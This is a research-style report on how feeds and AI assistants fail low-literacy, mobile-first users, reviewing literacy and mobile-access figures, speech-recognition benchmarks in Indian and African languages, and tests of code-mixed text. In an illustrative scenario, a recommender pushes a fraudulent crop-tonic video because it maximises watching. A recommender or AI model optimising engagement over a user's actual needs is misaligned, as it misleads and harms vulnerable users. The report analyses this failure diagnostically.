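# How Feeds and AI Assistants Fail Low-Literacy, Mobile-First Users

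## The people, their phones and the systems they use

Low-literacy, mobile-first users are people who go online only or mainly through a phone and who cannot read or write well enough to use a text interface without help. They use two kinds of AI system: feeds, which choose the posts and videos a person sees, and assistants, which answer questions. Both learn from data about people. Someone who rarely types, never rates an answer and borrows her son's phone leaves little data, and some of it looks like his. If these users get poor service, one plausible reason is that companies tune their models on the ratings of other, better-schooled people. Systems can also fail them in several other ways, and each failure needs a different repair.

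### Who is online, and on whose phone

Worldwide, 739 million adults lack basic literacy, according to UNDP's *The words that change lives* (2026). The count is for 2024, and two-thirds of these adults are women, according to UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*. UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) puts literacy among people aged 15 and over at 88% worldwide, up from 86% in 2015. In Sub-Saharan Africa it is 69%.

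These figures use a low standard for literacy. The UN's *Target 4.6 replacement proposal from Singapore metadata* defines a literate person as someone who can "read and write, with understanding, a short, simple statement about everyday life". This yes-or-no measure doesn't capture the range of skill in between, and in many countries people report their own literacy, or that of others in their household, without being tested. Some surveys now ask people to read a sentence.

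So 739 million is a poor estimate of the number of low-literacy users. It leaves out the many people who count as literate in the statistics because they can read a short sentence, but who would be lost in a privacy menu. This report counts them as low-literacy users. The figure also includes a great many people who are not online. *The Evolving Landscape of Digital Inclusion in India* (Ganguly, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how many, using a national survey of 47,473 households from 2022 to 2024. Among people aged 15 and over, 7.4% of those with no formal education used the internet, compared with 54.8% of those who had reached the last years of secondary school and 79.2% of graduates.

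Age probably explains some of that gradient, since only 9.4% of Indians over 60 were online and older people tend to have had less schooling. Internet use will also have risen since the survey. Still, an unschooled person who was online in those years was unusual, and perhaps was younger than average or had more help from relatives. Studies that recruit such users draw from a small, selected group, so a finding that they cope well may not apply to unschooled people in general.

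Mobile internet use keeps growing. At the end of 2025, 4.8 billion people, or 59% of the world, used it and about 3.4 billion did not, according to a summary of *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2026* by GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade body. *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026*, also from GSMA, estimates that 65% of women in low- and middle-income countries use mobile internet and 810 million do not. The share for men is 74%, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Report*, a trade-press summary. GSMA reports that women are 12% less likely than men to use mobile internet, which is the nine-point difference divided by the men's 74%. This relative gap is 25% in South Asia and 26% in Sub-Saharan Africa. The numbers come from about 16,000 face-to-face interviews in 14 countries, with modelling to fill in the rest, so the regional totals are estimates.

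The trade body GSMA defines mobile internet users differently in two of its reports. *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2025* (2025) counts anyone who went online on a phone in the past three months, whoever owned the phone. *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) counts only people with their own device, so a woman who watches videos on her husband's phone every evening is a user in the first report but not in the second. According to the second report, a further 710 million people went online in 2024 on a phone that was not mainly theirs. Its headline shares for that year (58% connected, 38% covered by a network but not using it, 4% without coverage) already add up to 100%, so these 710 million must be counted among the people it treats as offline.

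Low literacy, phone-only access, borrowed phones and mixed languages often appear together in descriptions of these users, but they are separate traits. In GSMA's 2024 survey, 87% of women and 81% of men who use the internet in Pakistan did so exclusively on a phone, as did 91% and 84% in Senegal. Those groups are far too large to consist only of people who struggle to read. In India, Ganguly and colleagues found that only 23.1% of even the richest fifth of households had a computer, and that nearly half of graduates did not use one. Being mobile-first is normal in these countries, and only some mobile-first users have low literacy.

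Needing help is a closer but imperfect match. Among Indian households that used any digital service, 32% of those with no education needed help from someone outside the household, compared with 13.7% of those with a graduate. The question leaves out help from inside the home, such as a grandson typing for his grandmother. In Pakistan, 31% of women already online named difficulty reading and writing as a barrier to using mobile internet more, and 29% named shared access to a phone, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistan's mobile internet gender gap falls to 8 percent* (2026). The most relevant figure here would be the share of women who named both, which these two percentages don't show.

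Code-switching fits this group of users least well, because many people who do it are highly educated. It means moving between languages within a conversation or a sentence, and some researchers call it code-mixing. *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* (2019) describes it as most common among peers with similar fluency in each language, and finds it in newspaper headlines and classrooms as well as in chat. But in India, fluent English is largely a privilege of the urban upper classes, while Hinglish, the blend of Hindi and English, is open to far more people, according to The Conversation's *The rise and rise of Hinglish in India*. In that article, one of the researchers on a study of Hinglish reports that the team interviewed 24 people who claimed to be bilingual and asked them to speak only Hindi. None managed it, and 18.5% of what they said was English. Some speakers,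 then, mix languages because they have no unmixed language to fall back on, rather than as a stylistic choice.

Twenty-four interviews cannot show how mixing varies with schooling. The Caravan's *In Communicado* gives one example of the variety, describing northern Indians who put English terms into Hindi syntax and add some Punjabi, Haryanvi and Urdu. A test set of Hindi-English messages written by university students may therefore be a good test of mixed language and still reveal very little about how a system handles messages from a farmer, who mixes other languages in other places.

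### Feeds, assistants and preference training

In rough outline, a recommender, the system behind a feed, gathers hundreds or thousands of posts it could show, and a model predicts whether the user will watch each one to the end, like it, share it, comment on it or scroll past. A formula combines these predictions into a single score, and the highest-scoring posts go to the top of the screen. The system then records what the user actually does, which is collectively called engagement, and engineers use those records to train the next version. A feed appeals to people who cannot read because it fills with videos without any typing or search terms, but it leaves them with almost no way to show what they want except by watching.

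In a voice assistant, speech recognition turns sound into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. Each stage receives only the previous stage's output, so if the recogniser loses a word, the language model can only guess it from context. Some newer assistants feed the sound straight into one large model, which removes the transcript but can still misrecognise words. Even when a transcript is perfect, the language model may struggle if the speaker mixes languages. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a review of 327 studies, concluded that most language models still had this problem as of October 2025.

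Developers use preference training to help turn a raw language model into an assistant. A model trained only on billions of pages of text can continue a passage, but it hasn't been trained to be helpful. So the developer has it write several answers to the same question and pays people, called raters, to pick the best one. After many thousands of these choices, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer a rater would pick. The developer then adjusts the assistant step by step towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant's answers come to reflect the raters' preferences about length, formality, caution and when to ask a question back. This works well if the raters resemble the users, but users' own preferences influence the assistant only if their reactions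 are included in the training data.

### Four ways to fail one farmer

It helps to distinguish between a missing ability, a wrong objective, unrepresentative ratings and misattributed feedback. All four failures can produce the same visible result, which is that a user asks once and doesn't come back.

Kamla is an invented wheat farmer in eastern Uttar Pradesh who left school at age eight. The phone she uses is her husband's, and their teenage son has it most evenings. She sends an AI assistant a voice note: "Dealer bola spray karo, lekin patta abhi bhi yellow hai. Urea daalein?" She is saying that the dealer told her to spray but the leaf is still yellow, and asking whether to apply urea, a nitrogen fertiliser.

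Kamla says "urea", but the recogniser writes "area", so the language model explains how to measure a field. The system has the right objective and would help her if it transcribed the word correctly, but it lacks the ability to recognise her speech reliably. Training the recogniser on more recordings of people who talk like her would probably fix this.

Now suppose the transcript is right. Yellow leaves on wheat can come from too little nitrogen, waterlogged roots or a fungus called rust, so a sensible reply would ask Kamla whether a yellow powder comes off on her finger. Instead she gets seven points in textbook Hindi, which take two minutes to read aloud. The raters had compared answers on a laptop screen, where thorough ones looked better. In that case the ratings would be unrepresentative, and more speech recordings wouldn't help. The fix would be to change who rates, or to have raters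 listen instead of read. But one long answer doesn't prove that the ratings are the cause. Long answers could also come from the text the model was first trained on, or from standing instructions that the company wrote. To show that the ratings are responsible, somebody has to compare the model before and after preference training, or show the same answers to the raters and to people like Kamla and see whether they choose differently.

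She gives up and opens a video app, where a man promises that his tonic will turn any leaf green in three days. She watches the video twice, partly because she cannot read the comments calling him a fraud. The recommender had correctly predicted that she would watch to the end, but it was pursuing the wrong objective, because what she will watch is not necessarily what she needs. Better data would make this problem worse, since a recommender trained only on wheat farmers would find the tonic video even faster.

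In the evening Kamla's son uses the phone. He watches cricket and skips everything about crops, and the app, which treats the two of them as one user, records a loss of interest in wheat. He also asks the assistant for help with his English homework. If the assistant keeps a memory of earlier conversations, it may take Kamla for a student the next morning and answer her in English. Better raters or a better objective would not help, because the feedback is real but credited to the wrong person. The household needs separate profiles, or a system that relies less on its own history.

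Misattributed feedback, unrepresentative ratings and a wrong objective are alignment failures because they all leave a system pursuing something other than what Kamla wants or needs. The misheard "urea" is a plain recognition error, and if such errors counted as misalignment, the word would cover every bug in every program. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because someone decided which languages to collect recordings in, and a company that cares about average accuracy across paying customers will work on Kamla's speech last. But in that case the objective at fault is the company's, and the recogniser's own failure is still only that it is bad at recognising her speech.

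A missing ability can still hide the other three problems. As long as the assistant mishears "urea" as "area", nobody finds out whether it would have answered a question about urea well. The company looks at Kamla's short sessions, blames the speech recognition, fixes it, and only then discovers that the assistant answers with a two-minute lecture. A researcher can make the opposite mistake by typing Kamla's question in tidy English, getting an excellent reply and concluding that the assistant works well for her.

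Poor voice recognition can also cause other failures. People whom an assistant cannot understand stop using it and so stop rating its answers. If the developer then collects feedback from active users, that feedback comes from people the system already served. If the app mishears Kamla, she cannot search by voice, so she watches whatever the feed offers, and her viewing history becomes the only record of what she wants. An assistant that tells family members apart by voice may attribute her questions to her sister-in-law. These effects are plausible given how the systems work, but only measurement can show how often they occur. The simplest first measurement is to correct the transcript by hand, run the question again and check whether the answer improves.

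## Speech recognition in India and Africa

People who cannot type need automatic speech recognition (ASR) to use an assistant. The software cuts a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice has at each pitch. One neural network turns those measurements into numbers that describe the sounds. A second network turns the numbers into text, one word or part of a word at a time. Its output depends on both the sounds and the words it has already written, because it has learned from its training data which words tend to follow others.

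This helps when a passing lorry drowns out part of a word. But when a sound matches little in the training recordings, the network still writes something, and its output leans towards whatever was common in them. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) quotes a speaker who mixes English with Yoruba, a Nigerian language in which "mo" means "I". One recogniser transcribed "mo love airports, but mo hate flying" as "Molov Airport Bomo eight flying".

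A language model might work out what the speaker meant from that, since the text is obvious nonsense. It is less likely to catch a plausible mistake, like the "area" that replaced Kamla's "urea". *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) reports a Hindi error in which *gehun* (wheat) was transcribed as *gaon* (village), so a question about disease in the wheat becomes one about disease in the village.

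A user who can read could notice the wrong word on the screen and repeat the intended word, but a low-literacy user hears only the answer and has to work out from its oddness that the system got one word wrong. In a longer conversation, the wrong word also stays in the text the model processes before each reply, so the next answer may be about the village too.

### One wrong word in ten

Researchers usually score recognisers by word error rate (WER). They line up the software's transcript with one that a person made and count the words that the software substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I). If the human transcript has N words, then

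WER = (S + D + I) / N

WER counts every word error equally, whether or not it changes the meaning. If a recogniser transcribes the question "How much mancozeb should I mix per litre for tomatoes?" but writes "mango" instead of "mancozeb", a pesticide that kills fungus, it has made one substitution in ten words. The WER is 10%, which is good for Indian field recordings, but the answer will be useless. If the recogniser had only dropped "should", the WER would also have been 10%, but the answer would have been fine.

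Chandrashekar and colleagues at Digital Green, which runs a farm-advice service called Farmer.Chat, address this problem by weighting the words. Core farming terms such as crops and pests count 4, related ones such as soil and weather 3, quantities and places 2, and everything else 1. The agriculture-weighted WER is the total weight of the errors divided by the total weight of the words in the human transcript. If "mancozeb" and "tomatoes" count 4 each, "litre" 2 and the other seven words 1 each, the question has a total weight of 17. Omitting "mancozeb" now gives an error rate of 4/17, or 24%, while omitting "should" gives 1/17, or 6%.

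The weighting changes which system ranks first. On Hindi recordings from Bihar, Google's speech-to-text service had the lowest plain WER of ten systems, at 16.2%, but ranked fifth on weighted WER, at 24.5%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a plain WER of 18.5% and the lowest weighted WER, at 13.3%.

The weights are the team's own judgement, and nobody has tested whether they predict bad advice. Among the frequent Hindi confusions, the recognisers wrote *dabav* (pressure) for *dava* (medicine, including the kind farmers spray) 200 times, which would ruin a question. They also wrote *makai* for *makka* 124 times, but both words mean maize, so some of the errors that the measure penalises most heavily do no harm.

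Chandrashekar and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4o, judge whether each transcript was good enough to answer the farmer's question. They used the transcripts from the system with the lowest WER in each language. GPT-4o rated 37% of the Hindi transcripts poor or unusable, but only 27% of the Telugu ones, although the Telugu WER was twice as high (33.2% versus 16%). Odia did worst, with half of its transcripts rated poor or unusable. The Telugu result is hard to interpret because no human expert checked the grades, and GPT-4o may be more lenient in one language than another. Shorter questions could also explain it. Still, the share of inadequate Hindi transcripts appears to be much higher than a reader would expect from a 16% WER.

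Other people's voices caused a large share of the errors. Farmers and extension workers (field advisers) made the 10,934 recordings on their phones, often with others talking nearby. When a recogniser correctly transcribes a bystander's speech, every word counts as an insertion error. Keeping only the main speaker's words cut Gemini's Hindi word error rate (WER) from 53.5% to 18.5%.

### Language and district

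*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. It uses 536 hours of unscripted phone conversations on everyday topics from 36,691 people in 15 languages, sampled so that each of 139 regions counts in proportion to its population. Of the 14 systems tested, Sarvam Audio, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, did best in most languages. It got 5.0% of words wrong in Hindi, but 20.9% in Bhojpuri and 24.8% in Maithili. Many people speak Bhojpuri at home in eastern Uttar Pradesh, where Kamla farms, but the Indian census files it under Hindi. A company that tested this system only on standard Hindi would underestimate its error rate for Bhojpuri speakers by a factor of about four.

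Some well-known products did far worse. OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe had a word error rate of 33.9% in Hindi, and a smaller version of the model had a rate of 295.9% in Gujarati. A rate that high means the software produced far more words than were spoken.

By district, the average error rate ranged from about 4% in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, to 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala. Much of that range reflects a difference between languages, since most people speak Hindi in Nainital and Malayalam in Mannarakkat. Some of it may also come from the way WER counts errors. Malayalam uses one long word where Hindi uses several, so a single wrong suffix makes a larger share of the sentence count as wrong.

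Error rates also vary widely within a single language. *Vimarsha* (Bhogale, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers all 22 languages listed in India's constitution, mapped the errors of IndicConformer, an open model from the Indian research group AI4Bharat. In Karnataka, where the main language is Kannada, the error rate was 18.2% in the southern district of Hassan and 54.9% in the northern district of Koppal. Speech recognition also works badly for people who move to another state. In Voice of India, error rates were 55% to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu.

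In *A study on the impact of region specific data*, Basu, Pavan and colleagues (2026) tested how much local recordings help. They trained separate copies of two small open models on speech from each of 25 districts, then tested each copy in the other districts with the same language. The Whisper copies got 34% of Hindi words wrong in their own district and 39% in the others. For Maithili the figures were 65% and 75%, and for Bengali 50% and 51%. Error tended to rise with distance, but the correlation was weak, averaging 0.21 for Whisper and 0.30 for the other model.

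The gain from training depends more on how badly the model performed beforehand than on the distance between districts. Before this training, Whisper's Hindi error rate was 134%. Training on seven to eleven hours of speech from one district removed most of the errors, and nearly all of that gain carried over to districts the model had no recordings from. These were small, old models with a lot of room to improve, so a large commercial system would gain less. For a badly served language, though, collecting a few hours of speech from anywhere in its area looks like a better first step than aiming for perfect local coverage.

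### Does schooling matter?

Voice of India reports errors by income but not by schooling. The differences between income groups are small, with slightly more errors for richer speakers, perhaps because they mix in more English. The team threw out recordings with poor sound. All the contributors had joined through an online platform and passed a screening task, so people who would struggle to sign up are probably missing.

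Vimarsha contains 43 hours of speech that field teams recorded from 5,099 speakers in 356 districts, spread by age, gender, occupation and education. It also includes 56 hours of difficult clips from online videos. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate more than five percentage points higher for speakers with no schooling than for graduates. This gap was largely absent in IndicConformer and in Sarvam AI's systems.

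Some speech recognisers do no worse with unschooled people than with others, so unclear speech alone doesn't explain why other recognisers do worse. The problem is in those recognisers, most likely in the recordings their developers trained them on. They lack an ability that developers know how to add, and neither preference training nor unrepresentative raters are needed to explain the gap.

I would put only moderate weight on this, because the no-gap systems come from the same two organisations as the benchmark.

 

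AI4Bharat and Sarvam AI also collected the field recordings by the same protocol as IndicVoices, the earlier speech collection used to train IndicConformer, so the test probably resembles that model's training data more than Gemini's. The type of speech may matter too. People who never learned to read cannot read sentences aloud, so their recordings probably include more free conversation. Gemini's error rate was nearly 39% on conversation, against 22% on read sentences. The type of speech can't fully explain Gemini's gap, though, because every system did worse on conversation and the others should then have shown a gap as well.

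Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, offer a comparison from a different setting. They used 162 interviews between patients and doctors or therapists at an Indian psychiatric and neurological hospital, recorded on Android phones in ordinary wards and consulting rooms. Sarvam's Saarika 2.5 had an error rate of 43.15% where the patient had no degree and 37.57% where the patient was a graduate. The results by language look less clear-cut:

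| Language of interview | Patient without a degree | Graduate patient |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 39.40% | 37.06% |
| English | 31.90% | 32.77% |
| Kannada | 54.27% | 48.86% |
| All three | 43.15% | 37.57% |

Within a single language, the gap between graduates and other patients averages about 2.3 points, less than half the overall gap of 5.6. Much of the rest arises because graduates more often gave their interviews in English, which Saarika transcribes best. The rates also appear to cover the doctor's speech as well as the patient's. Only three of the 162 recordings were of a patient with no formal education, so the study compares graduates with people who mostly went to school and provides little evidence about low-literacy users.

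In the same study, the median error rate was 56.75% for patients and 50.45% for doctors. Kumar and colleagues suggest that patients give short, broken answers and use more local words, and that the phone may have been further from them. The data included only seven doctors and therapists, so a few clear speakers could account for some of the difference.

How people talk to a phone may well matter more than their schooling. In Vimarsha, even IndicConformer got 67.4% of words wrong in very slow speech. In Voice of India, Amazon's error rate was 10.45% on clips longer than five seconds but 18.74% on clips under two seconds, which give the software little context. Someone new to voice assistants who speaks haltingly into a cheap phone might have all of these problems at once, but none of these studies measured how often that happens.

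The setting matters more. Sarvam's Saarika 2.5 got 6.2% of Hindi words wrong in Voice of India and 39% in the hospital interviews, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 18.5% wrong. Sarvam's system also trailed Google's in Digital Green's Hindi test, with an error rate of 28.7% against 16.2%. Indian-built systems lead in the two benchmarks whose authors include AI4Bharat researchers and trail in the two that other people made. The versions differ, so this isn't proof of favouritism, but buyers should want results from recordings similar to their own users' speech.

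### Mixed speech in Africa

For *AfriSwitch*, Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026) collected 61 hours of code-switched speech in 16 African languages and varieties from YouTube videos and podcasts. So far they have tested five systems on 12 of the 16. The table gives the average WER across those 12 and the individual WERs for three of them.

| System | Average | Swahili | Yoruba | Luganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
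| Sahara V2.5 | 35.93% | 34.12% | 45.54% | 43.87% |
| Omnilingual 7B (Meta) | 51.46% | 39.22% | 70.27% | 85.33% |
| Gemini 3.6 | 55.05% | 36.44% | 77.26% | 95.97% |
| ElevenLabs | 56.48% | 39.03% | 74.62% | 90.73% |
| Sahara V2 | 59.90% | 43.27% | 89.66% | 89.95% |

The systems would probably perform worse in real use. The team told each system the main language of every clip, which a phone assistant often has to identify, and people on podcasts tend to be practised speakers.

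An error rate also doesn't show what kind of words are missing. In one Swahili clip, a speaker says the team is doing "plaster work" and has finished 90% of it. Meta's Omnilingual left out the English phrase all three times and wrote only the Swahili around it. A language model reading that transcript would have the 90% figure but not the job it refers to. Omitting so few words barely raises the WER.

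Ashungafac and colleagues conclude that training aimed at African speech predicted accuracy better than a model's size or the number of languages it supports. Sahara V2.5 was more accurate than Omnilingual, a much larger model, in 11 of the 12 languages. A larger model can learn more patterns, but only those that occur in its training recordings, and a model that supports 1,600 languages may have been trained on very little speech in some of them.

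But the three researchers work for Intron Health, which makes Sahara, and Sahara V2 had the worst average in their table even though it was also built for African speech. The paper attributes the difference between the two versions to "targeted data and training decisions" without saying which. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that size and a long language list are not enough, but weaker evidence of what is enough.

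Okocha and Grant ran 11 systems on 2,000 short clips that mix English and Yoruba. The best had a word error rate of 66.1%. The eight that transcribed reasonably faithfully had hardly learned Yoruba. They got at least 96.6% of Yoruba words wrong, compared with between 33% and 46% of English words. Ignoring written accents and tone marks changed the scores very little, so these were not the cause.

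These systems got the first word after a switch into Yoruba wrong 95% to 100% of the time, compared with 40% to 53% after a switch back into English. Switching probably explains little of the Yoruba figure, because the systems got Yoruba words wrong everywhere. It may explain some of the English figure, which is a bit higher than the error rate for English words in general. The obvious first step for Yoruba is therefore to train on more Yoruba speech, before adding any special handling of switches. Sahara V2.5's 45.54% on different recordings suggests that much better results are already possible.

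The systems' ranking by overall word error rate had almost no relation to how well they recognised Yoruba words (a correlation of −0.10), because the systems differed mainly on the English words. Error rates rose from about 42% on mostly English clips to 83% on mostly Yoruba ones. In a country where people learn much of their English at school, a recogniser like this will presumably fail less-schooled speakers more often, even if it is equally accurate for any two people who say the same sentence.

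### Company scores and independent tests

Public scores are often much better than these. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) reports an average WER of 5.2% across 60 languages on FLEURS, a public set of sentences that people read aloud. Read speech lacks most of what makes speech hard to recognize, such as false starts, interruptions and changes of language. Developers can also download the test and tune their models to it, deliberately or not. Bhogale and colleagues found that systems with strong FLEURS scores often did substantially worse on Voice of India, which is why they keep most of their recordings private. An average over 60 languages can also hide a very bad result in one of them. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), which compares more than 60 systems, describes the field's testing as "saturated with short-form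 English".

Strict spelling rules, by contrast, inflate error rates. Many English loanwords have several spellings in Indian languages, and a test that accepts only one counts the others as errors. Allowing for these variants lowered error rates by 6.3 points in earlier work that Vimarsha builds on. Vimarsha and Voice of India both allow for them, but the hospital and Digital Green tests use plain WER, so their error rates are probably somewhat too high.

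The accuracy a company reports can be far from what users experience. Meta reported character error rates below 10% in 78% of the languages supported by Omnilingual, released in 2025, according to CIOL's *Meta's Omnilingual ASR Covers 1,600 Languages, Including Rare Indian Dialects*. Character error rate counts wrong letters, but a single wrong letter can make a whole word wrong. In Digital Green's Telugu test, for instance, Google's service got 16.2% of characters wrong but 33.2% of words. In Voice of India, independent researchers found that Omnilingual's larger model got 13.7% of words wrong in Hindi, 52.0% in Malayalam and 72.6% in Odia.

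In September 2026 Meta launched Muse Voice Transcribe, which transcribes speech as the person talks. Meta says the tool was trained on more than 70 languages, 25 of them validated, that it offers "seamless code-switching", and that it ranks first on a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (IANS, *Meta launches 'Muse Voice Transcribe' with native support for five Indian languages*, 2026). The five Indian languages it natively supports are Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam (Punjabi Jagran, *ਬੋਲਦੇ ਹੀ ਟੈਸਟ ’ਚ ਬਦਲ ਜਾਵੇਗੀ ਆਵਾਜ਼*, 2026).

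The first-place ranking is for English speech. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* describes about eight hours of test audio, consisting of speech to voice assistants, English speeches from the European Parliament and company earnings calls. Meta has published no error rates by language, as DataNorth's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe* points out, and has not named the 25 validated languages. Meta's training method also rewards the model for speed and a low word error rate. Unless Meta has adjusted that measure, the model gets no more reward for transcribing a pesticide's name correctly than for transcribing "should" correctly.

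Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Muse Voice Transcribe in an Indian language. The Voice of India team runs its private test on request. Sarvam Audio has the lowest error rates on that test, at 5.0% in Hindi, 14.2% in Tamil, 16.3% in Kannada, 18.2% in Telugu and 18.9% in Malayalam.

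## Mixed-language and romanised messages

Kamla can also ask her son to type the question for her. He writes it as he would to a friend: "dealer bola spray kro lekin patta abhi b yellow h, urea dale?" This is romanised Hindi, meaning Hindi typed in Latin letters, with some English words mixed in. Typing avoids speech recognition errors, such as mishearing "urea", but an assistant can still misread the message or answer in a language that Kamla doesn't speak.

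### From spelling to meaning

Romanised Hindi has no standard spelling. The son types "kro" for *karo* (do) and "h" for *hai* (is), but he may write both in full tomorrow. His "dale" stands for *daalein* (should we apply), but it is also an English word for a valley. Romanised Hindi also uses the same Latin letters for sounds that the Hindi script writes differently. "Patta" means a leaf here, but with a slightly different *t* it means a land lease, which farmers also ask about.

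Before a language model processes the message, software cuts it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list. Developers compile the list from strings that occur often in training text, so "yellow" is probably a single token, while "daalein" may break into three fragments that mean nothing in Hindi. A model can learn what a sequence of fragments means if the sequence appears often enough in its training text. But each spelling of a word produces a different sequence, so the model gets fewer examples of each.

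It is unclear how much tokenisation matters. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) ran 5,000 prompts in Indian scripts through two multilingual tokenisers and found no text that either one failed to represent. That rules out unrepresentable text, at least for those two tokenisers, but not the damage from splitting words into pieces. Splitting also makes text longer. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) found that the same content took many more tokens in Indian scripts than in English. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, hit its length limit in 12% to 22% of its replies to harmful requests in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Those prompts were not romanised, and romanised text would split differently.

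Some assistants next use a small classifier to label the message's language. *Multilingual Conversational AI for Financial Assistance* (Hazarika, Rajpoot and colleagues, 2025) compared two of these classifiers for TIFIN, an Indian investment company. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general-purpose model, correctly labelled 98.2% of pure Hindi messages, but only 85.4% of everyday Hinglish messages and 63.7% of Hinglish messages about money. IndicBERT, a model trained on Indian languages, correctly labelled 95.8% of the Hinglish messages about money. Technical topics bring in more English words, which probably explains the drop. Words like "spray" and "urea" in a farmer's message could have the same effect.

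The classifier correctly labelled "mera equity exposure kitna hai?" (how much is my equity exposure?) as Hinglish, but the language model often failed to connect "equity exposure" with the tool that calculates it. Before any fixes, the assistant's success rate on Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati and mixed queries was 20% to 45% lower than on English ones.

The company's solution was to have a language model rewrite every message in plain English, run its tools on that version, and then write the answer in the user's language. Hazarika and colleagues report that success rates then matched those for English, on their own test set and with a language model doing part of the grading. This looks like a good fix for a narrow service, but it has a weakness with messages like the son's. If the rewriting step takes "patta" to mean a lease, every later step receives a fluent English question about land.

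### How much mixing lowers accuracy

In *Indi-RomCoM*, Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on romanised messages that mix English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil. They took 100 items for each of seven tasks, including school maths, judging whether a product review is positive, and spotting toxic text. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrote each item at three levels of mixing. At the level labelled 25%, it kept the English sentence and replaced only key terms with Indian words. At 50% it also replaced connecting words and everyday nouns, and at 75% it added small grammatical words and whole clauses to the replacements. Transliteration software then put the results into Latin letters, giving 8,400 test messages.

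The table shows accuracy for six of the models, averaged over tasks and languages. The last column gives the share of replies to mixed messages that the team counted as English.

| Model | English | 25% level | 50% level | 75% level | Replies counted as English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7% | 63.4% | 61.9% | 61.2% | 35.9% |
| Sarvam-30B | 64.2% | 59.8% | 57.3% | 56.1% | 26.1% |
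| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% | 56.2% | 54.8% | 54.1% | 44.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 54.6% | 51.5% | 50.6% | 50.5% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-3B | 37.2% | 24.8% | 22.1% | 19.7% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.5% | 34.7% | 34.0% | 33.8% | 92.0% |

For most models, most of the drop in score came with the first few Indian words. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 5.3 points between English and the lowest level of mixing, and only 2.2 more by the highest. A few weak models, such as Qwen3-14B, did better on mixed text than on English, which is hard to explain. Three other models have identical scores in every column, almost certainly because of a copying error, so their results are best ignored.

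The mixing levels are milder than their labels suggest, so the small extra drop at higher levels doesn't show that heavy mixing is harmless. On average, 25%, 29% and 36% of words were replaced at the three levels, and in the product reviews the share was only 9% even at the top level. Some sample sentences in the paper look much more heavily mixed than that, so the measure may miss some of the mixing.

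Das and colleagues also put three worked examples before each question. Accuracy rose by several points, but it rose in English too, and Claude's gap between English and the top level narrowed only from 7.5 points to 7.0. Confusion about the task's format therefore doesn't fully explain the gap. Token splitting could be part of the reason, but the team published no results for the measure of it they defined.

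All these messages are synthetic. They began as existing test items, most of them far from anything a farmer would ask, and software chose the spellings. One Tamil sample spells *kelvi* (question) as "ghelvi", which few Tamil speakers would type, and shortcuts like "kro" and "h" are probably rare in the test messages. Real messages could be easier or harder for models. The top of the model ranking is also a little suspect, because one Claude model wrote the mixed text and another scored highest on it.

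The counts of English replies need even more caution. Every prompt asked the model to answer in the language and script of the message, because in a pilot without that instruction every model defaulted to English. The team counted a reply as English if more than 70% of its words were English. But many of the messages also exceeded that threshold, so a model could match the mix perfectly and still be counted as replying in English. Two models that the team trained on mixed text scored 99.9% on this measure, which the team attributes to their use of Latin letters. The same fault may have inflated the 97.5% for LLaMA-3.1-70B. Comparisons between models are probably more reliable, and the models trained for Indian languages did best. The lowest rate of English replies was 16.5%, for Airavata, an older Hindi model.

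### Choosing the language of the reply

People who mix languages rarely say which one they want the reply in. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, looked at 335 conversations in which people mixed Korean and English with a chatbot, and only 45 specified the language of the reply. They then built two kinds of test prompt. In the simple kind, one language supplies the grammar and the other a few nouns, and native speakers agreed that the reply should use the language of the grammar. In the complex kind, the instruction is in one language and the text to work on is in the other, and the expected language depends on the task. Someone who asks in Korean for a summary of an English article expects Korean, but if they ask for corrections to an English letter, they expect English.

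Five models chose the expected language 61% to 86% of the time on simple prompts and 58% to 68% on complex ones. When the prompt stated which language to use, all five were nearly perfect. The models can therefore write both languages well enough, but they often misjudge which one the person wants. This is closer to misalignment than to a missing ability, although inferring an unstated preference is also an ability.

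The models made most of their errors on prompts that used English grammar with some Korean nouns. Gemini 3 Pro replied to these in English only 22% of the time, and GPT-5.1 only 24%. When the grammar was Korean, models replied in Korean more than 99% of the time. Their choice of language tended to follow superficial features of the prompt, such as how many letters were Korean and whether the last word was Korean. Asking the models to decide on a language before answering often made the results worse, because they chose the wrong language and usually kept to it.

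Oh and colleagues also compared two families of open models before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The trained versions replied in Korean more often, including when they should have used English. This is some evidence that preference training can distort a model's choice of language, but the trained versions had also learned from example answers, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

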